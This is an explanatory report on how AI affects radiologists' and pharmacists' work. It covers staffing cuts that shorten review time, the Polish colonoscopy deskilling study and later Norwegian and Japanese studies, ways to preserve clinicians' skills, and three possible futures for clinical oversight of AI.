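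AI can increase the number of scans. In the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the physician Dhruv Khullar asks whether AI's efficiency will reduce the number of health workers. According to Hindustan Times, AI may shorten each task but also detect more abnormalities, which lead to more follow-up. A shadow on a lung scan can lead to another scan, a biopsy and several appointments. AI eye screening may have the same effect, since patients with a positive result need to see a specialist. Eadicicco also describes AI software that produces a good MRI image from fewer measurements, so a hospital can scan more patients in a day.

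Demand for radiologists could still fall. The number of scans can't grow forever, and some programmes have a fixed number of patients. Breast-screening services invite women by age, so reading scans faster doesn't bring in more women. MASAI's 44% reduction in readings could therefore lead fairly directly to fewer hours of work for radiologists, apart from the time needed to follow up the extra cancers detected.

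Patients' need for radiologists also doesn't guarantee jobs. AuntMinnieEurope's *RCR releases latest data on workforce* reports that 36% of UK radiology departments had a hiring freeze for radiologists in 2025, up from 19% in 2024. Yet nearly a million scan results in England took more than a month to arrive, and UK spending on short-term measures such as outsourcing reached a record £362 million, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *NHS spent £1.4B on radiologist shortage fixes in 5 years*. A hospital short of money may treat AI as a reason to leave posts empty even when patients are waiting.

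### Pharmacists' move from dispensing to clinical work

Pharmacists began moving from dispensing to clinical work before AI could help much with either. Since January 2024, pharmacies in England have treated seven common conditions, such as sore throats and simple urinary infections, under the Pharmacy First scheme. In 2026, new UK pharmacists began to qualify with the right to prescribe. Both changes came from law and payment reforms, so they aren't evidence of how AI affects the job.

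The evidence that AI itself is moving pharmacists into clinical work is mostly plans. NUHS, in Singapore, wants its pharmacists to use the time AI saves to join ward rounds and lead care for long-term conditions such as heart failure, diabetes and kidney disease. It argues that the current workload is increasingly hard to sustain with a shrinking workforce. The tools are not due until the end of 2027, so nobody can yet measure whether they lead pharmacists to do more clinical work.

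Patel expects insurance approvals, paperwork and the search for high-risk patients to change most within five years. She thinks AI will never replace the conversation with a frightened patient who has just left hospital with six new medicines. She may be right, but it is unclear how many pharmacists employers will pay to have such conversations.

There is much better evidence for delegating final verification to technicians than to machines. A 2011 review of 11 studies by Alex Adams and colleagues found that trained technicians' checks were 99.6% accurate on average, compared with 99.3% for pharmacists' checks. When Iowa tried technician verification in community pharmacies, pharmacists spent less of their day on dispensing and more on patient care. In the tablet-recognition experiments described earlier, a pharmacist always made the final decision, so the results support using AI to help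 the person checking, not to replace them.

If technicians take over final verification, pharmacists can spend more time on order review, which could make patients safer. Technicians would struggle with order review, which requires more knowledge of the patient and the drug.

### Where staffing cuts remove the time for checks

An employer can use the time AI saves to improve checks, give staff other work or cut staff. Suppose hospital pharmacists review 1,000 orders a day and spend one minute on each. AI then highlights 200 orders, and the pharmacists glance at each of the other 800 for 15 seconds. This reduces the time spent on those 800 orders from 800 minutes to 200.

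| Pharmacist time available | Time for each highlighted order |
|---|---|
| 1,000 minutes (no cut) | 4 minutes |
| 500 minutes (cut by half) | 1½ minutes |
| 250 minutes (cut by three-quarters) | 15 seconds |

A pharmacist still approves every order in all three rows, but the time available for the riskiest orders depends on the size of the cut. With no cuts, pharmacists can study those orders four times as long as before, while with the largest cut they can only glance at them, as they do at the other orders.

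Order review is especially vulnerable to such cuts because it is easier to count the minutes saved than the errors a pharmacist would have caught. Radiology departments with long queues may instead keep all their staff but expect each radiologist to read more scans, which leaves just as little time to question the AI.

Cuts can also remove the staff a hospital needs when its software fails. If Vara's autonomous mammogram software began to perform poorly, a screening programme that had already lost half its readers couldn't have radiologists read every image for long. The remaining radiologists would also need to read as well without AI as they did before.

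### The Polish colonoscopy study

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice because a machine now does the task. The best-known evidence for it in medicine comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). The paper studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software at the end of 2021. The software then switched on or off automatically by date, so doctors used it on some days but not others.

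The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the software arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years' experience on average. The main outcome was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

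| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, switched off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, switched on | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex (odds ratio 0.69). The two lead researchers told GI & Hepatology News that they had expected at most a small effect and that the result "points to a genuine change in behavior". They suspect that doctors who get used to the software's help become less focused without it.

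In the last row of the table, detection with AI switched on was about three points lower than before the software arrived, although this difference could be due to chance. If the doctors had only become worse at working alone, detection with AI should have been at least as high as before. Something else may therefore have lowered detection on days with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that AI looked better in earlier trials than it really was, because doctors in those trials had become worse at working without it.

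One possible cause is a change in patients. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on January 1, 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose by about three-quarters. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas. They were slightly younger, but more of them were men, who have more adenomas. The researchers could adjust for both differences, but they didn't know why more than a third of the patients were having a colonoscopy.

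Doctors may also have hurried. The study has no record of how long they spent looking at the bowel as they withdrew the camera.

Part of the fall could also be a return to normal after an unusually good period, which statisticians call regression to the mean. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, 12.1 points. The two centres that started at about 22% fell much less. The five female doctors dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% and the 14 male doctors from 25.2% to 22.4%, though this difference could be chance. If AI had reduced attention generally, the fall would probably have been more even.

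The harm to patients is also uncertain, because the number of advanced adenomas, which are the most likely to become cancer, hardly changed. A comparison with similar centres that had not introduced AI would have addressed many of these doubts, but the study did not include one. Its result is a serious warning, but it does not prove deskilling. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over decades. If AI did cause the fall, a temporary lapse in attention seems a more likely explanation, and that should be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

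### Did later studies find the same decline?

*Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI only in the Polish study. Two later studies looked for the same effect and did not find it.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. "Inexperienced" doctors had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the study. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

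| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly worse after AI than before it. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). This makes a fall as large as the one in the Polish study unlikely, although the two studies counted different things. A smaller fall is still possible.

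The Norwegian study isn't a true replication of the Polish one, because its doctors had stopped using AI altogether by the time the researchers tested them. The Polish doctors were still switching between days with and without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using the software.

A Japanese study is closer to the Polish design. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) reports on a hospital that installed AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms from 2021 to 2023, so doctors worked both with and without it. Among 4,712 matched patients, detection without AI did not decline over the three years. Pedersen and colleagues object that doctors may have improved with practice over that time, which could have hidden some deskilling. Even so, the Japanese result is hard to reconcile with a large, lasting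 loss of skill.

### Trainees who learn with AI

Another danger is that trainees who always have AI may never learn to do the task well without it. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports an editorial's warning that AI could be a crutch that hides a trainee's weaknesses until someone takes it away. In Norway, AI clearly helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on. After it was removed, their results were about the same as at the start, after adjusting for differences between doctors. AI had neither taught them to find more polyps nor made them worse at it. However, three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The doctors had also gained well over a year of experience by then, which should have improved their results even without AI.

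*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025) is more encouraging. It compared the later, independent work of doctors trained with AI and doctors trained without it. The AI-trained doctors found adenomas in a larger share of their patients, by 5.3 percentage points, and spent about 0.8 minutes longer looking. They may have learned from the software where polyps are easily missed, or that looking longer helps. The study covered 6,000 patients but only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could explain the gap. If the AI-trained doctors still had AI in their later work, the result wouldn't show what they could do alone.

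Inexperienced doctors also seem to lean on AI the most. For *When AI Meets Expertise*, Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 Canadian doctors who had used polyp-detection software. Early-career doctors tended to respond to every alert, mid-career doctors mostly used the software as a backup, and most late-career doctors turned it off because the false alarms distracted them. So the doctors most able to catch the software's mistakes were the least likely to use it. With so few interviews, this is only weak evidence about doctors in general.

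### Can practice and testing preserve skills?

Barkun and colleagues suggest that doctors early in their careers should practise both with and without AI. The Polish doctors already did both, performing 47% of their colonoscopies without AI after the software arrived, yet their detection without it still fell. If deskilling caused the fall, regular practice did not prevent it. If something else did, the study is not evidence that doctors need the practice. A proper test would randomly assign doctors to different amounts of work without AI and then give them all the same cases.

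A training day without AI could also leave some patients with polyps that the software would have pointed out. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in about 40% of patients with AI and 32% without. Practising on recorded cases avoids this problem. In real work, the software can hide its marks until the doctor has finished looking, as it did in MASAI, so the doctor practises unaided but can still go back for anything they missed.

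Hospitals would find it hard to assess doctors regularly using ordinary patients, because each doctor sees too few of them. To have an 80% chance of noticing that one doctor's detection rate had fallen from 28% to 22%, a hospital would need about 800 of that doctor's colonoscopies from before the change and 800 from after. The Polish doctors averaged 42 before and 34 after. Hospitals would need far fewer cases if they tested doctors on a set of recorded cases with known answers, because the set can contain plenty of disease and every doctor sees the same cases. Breast-screening readers in the UK already read such sets under a scheme called PERFORMS.

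A useful assessment would include cases with wrong AI advice as well as cases without AI. A radiologist who reads well alone may still miss a cancer that the software hasn't marked, as the eye-tracking experiment found. Hospitals often rely on staff to disagree with the AI when it is wrong, so they need to test that skill.

Patel argues that pharmacy schools must keep teaching students to calculate doses by hand, because "verification without foundational knowledge is just rubber-stamping". In her research, only 17.5% of pharmacy students judged a chatbot's answer fit for clinical use without changes. However, students who know they are in an exercise expect to find faults, and a pharmacist halfway through a long shift may not.

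Not every skill is worth preserving. Wu notes that some skills in reading conventional X-rays became less important after CT and MRI arrived. A hospital should preserve a skill if staff use it to check the software or need it when the software fails. Otherwise, the training time might be better spent on something else.

### Three possible futures

The three arrangements below could exist side by side, even in one hospital.

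| | What must be true | Signs that it is happening |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinicians review AI** | Reviewers keep the skill and time to find errors, and their corrections do more good than harm | Clinicians sign more cases per hour, and hospitals publish how many planted errors they catch |
| **Clinicians handle exceptions** | AI recognises the cases it is likely to get wrong | Screening programmes stop reading mammograms that AI has cleared, and Utah's pilots move to reviewing samples |
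| **Routine care without a clinician** | AI can get the facts from real patients, and someone compensates those it harms | States license AI to prescribe, insurers pay for AI visits, and fewer patients see a doctor first |

When clinicians review AI output, most people keep their jobs, but the work changes. A radiologist might correct draft reports all day, and a pharmacist might approve drug lists that AI has prepared. Current law and liability rules favour this arrangement because they hold a named person responsible. However, the review could easily become a formality.

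If clinicians handle only exceptions, hospitals may need fewer clinicians, but not in proportion to the cases AI completes, because the easiest 60% of cases might take only 30% of the time. The remaining work would be harder and more tiring, though a radiologist who sees disease more often may miss it less often. Trainees learn what normal looks like from large numbers of normal scans. AI would handle most of those, so trainees would need collections of old scans to learn from.

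Routine care without a clinician would change jobs the most, but it has the weakest evidence behind it. Nolla's acne pilot is an early example, but physicians still review its prescriptions. A large trial in which AI alone cared for ordinary patients at least as well as a clinic would be much stronger evidence than another high score on written cases. Rajiva Gupta, a doctor writing in Hindustan Times, warns that India must avoid AI-only care for people who can't afford a doctor. His concern is reasonable, though for some of those people the alternative may be no care.

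A shift in the number of training posts could be an early sign of any of these changes, because hospitals that expect to need fewer specialists can stop training them long before they dismiss anyone. Such a decision is slow to reverse. In the US projections, adding training posts leads to nearly 5,500 more radiologists by 2055 than leaving the number of posts unchanged.
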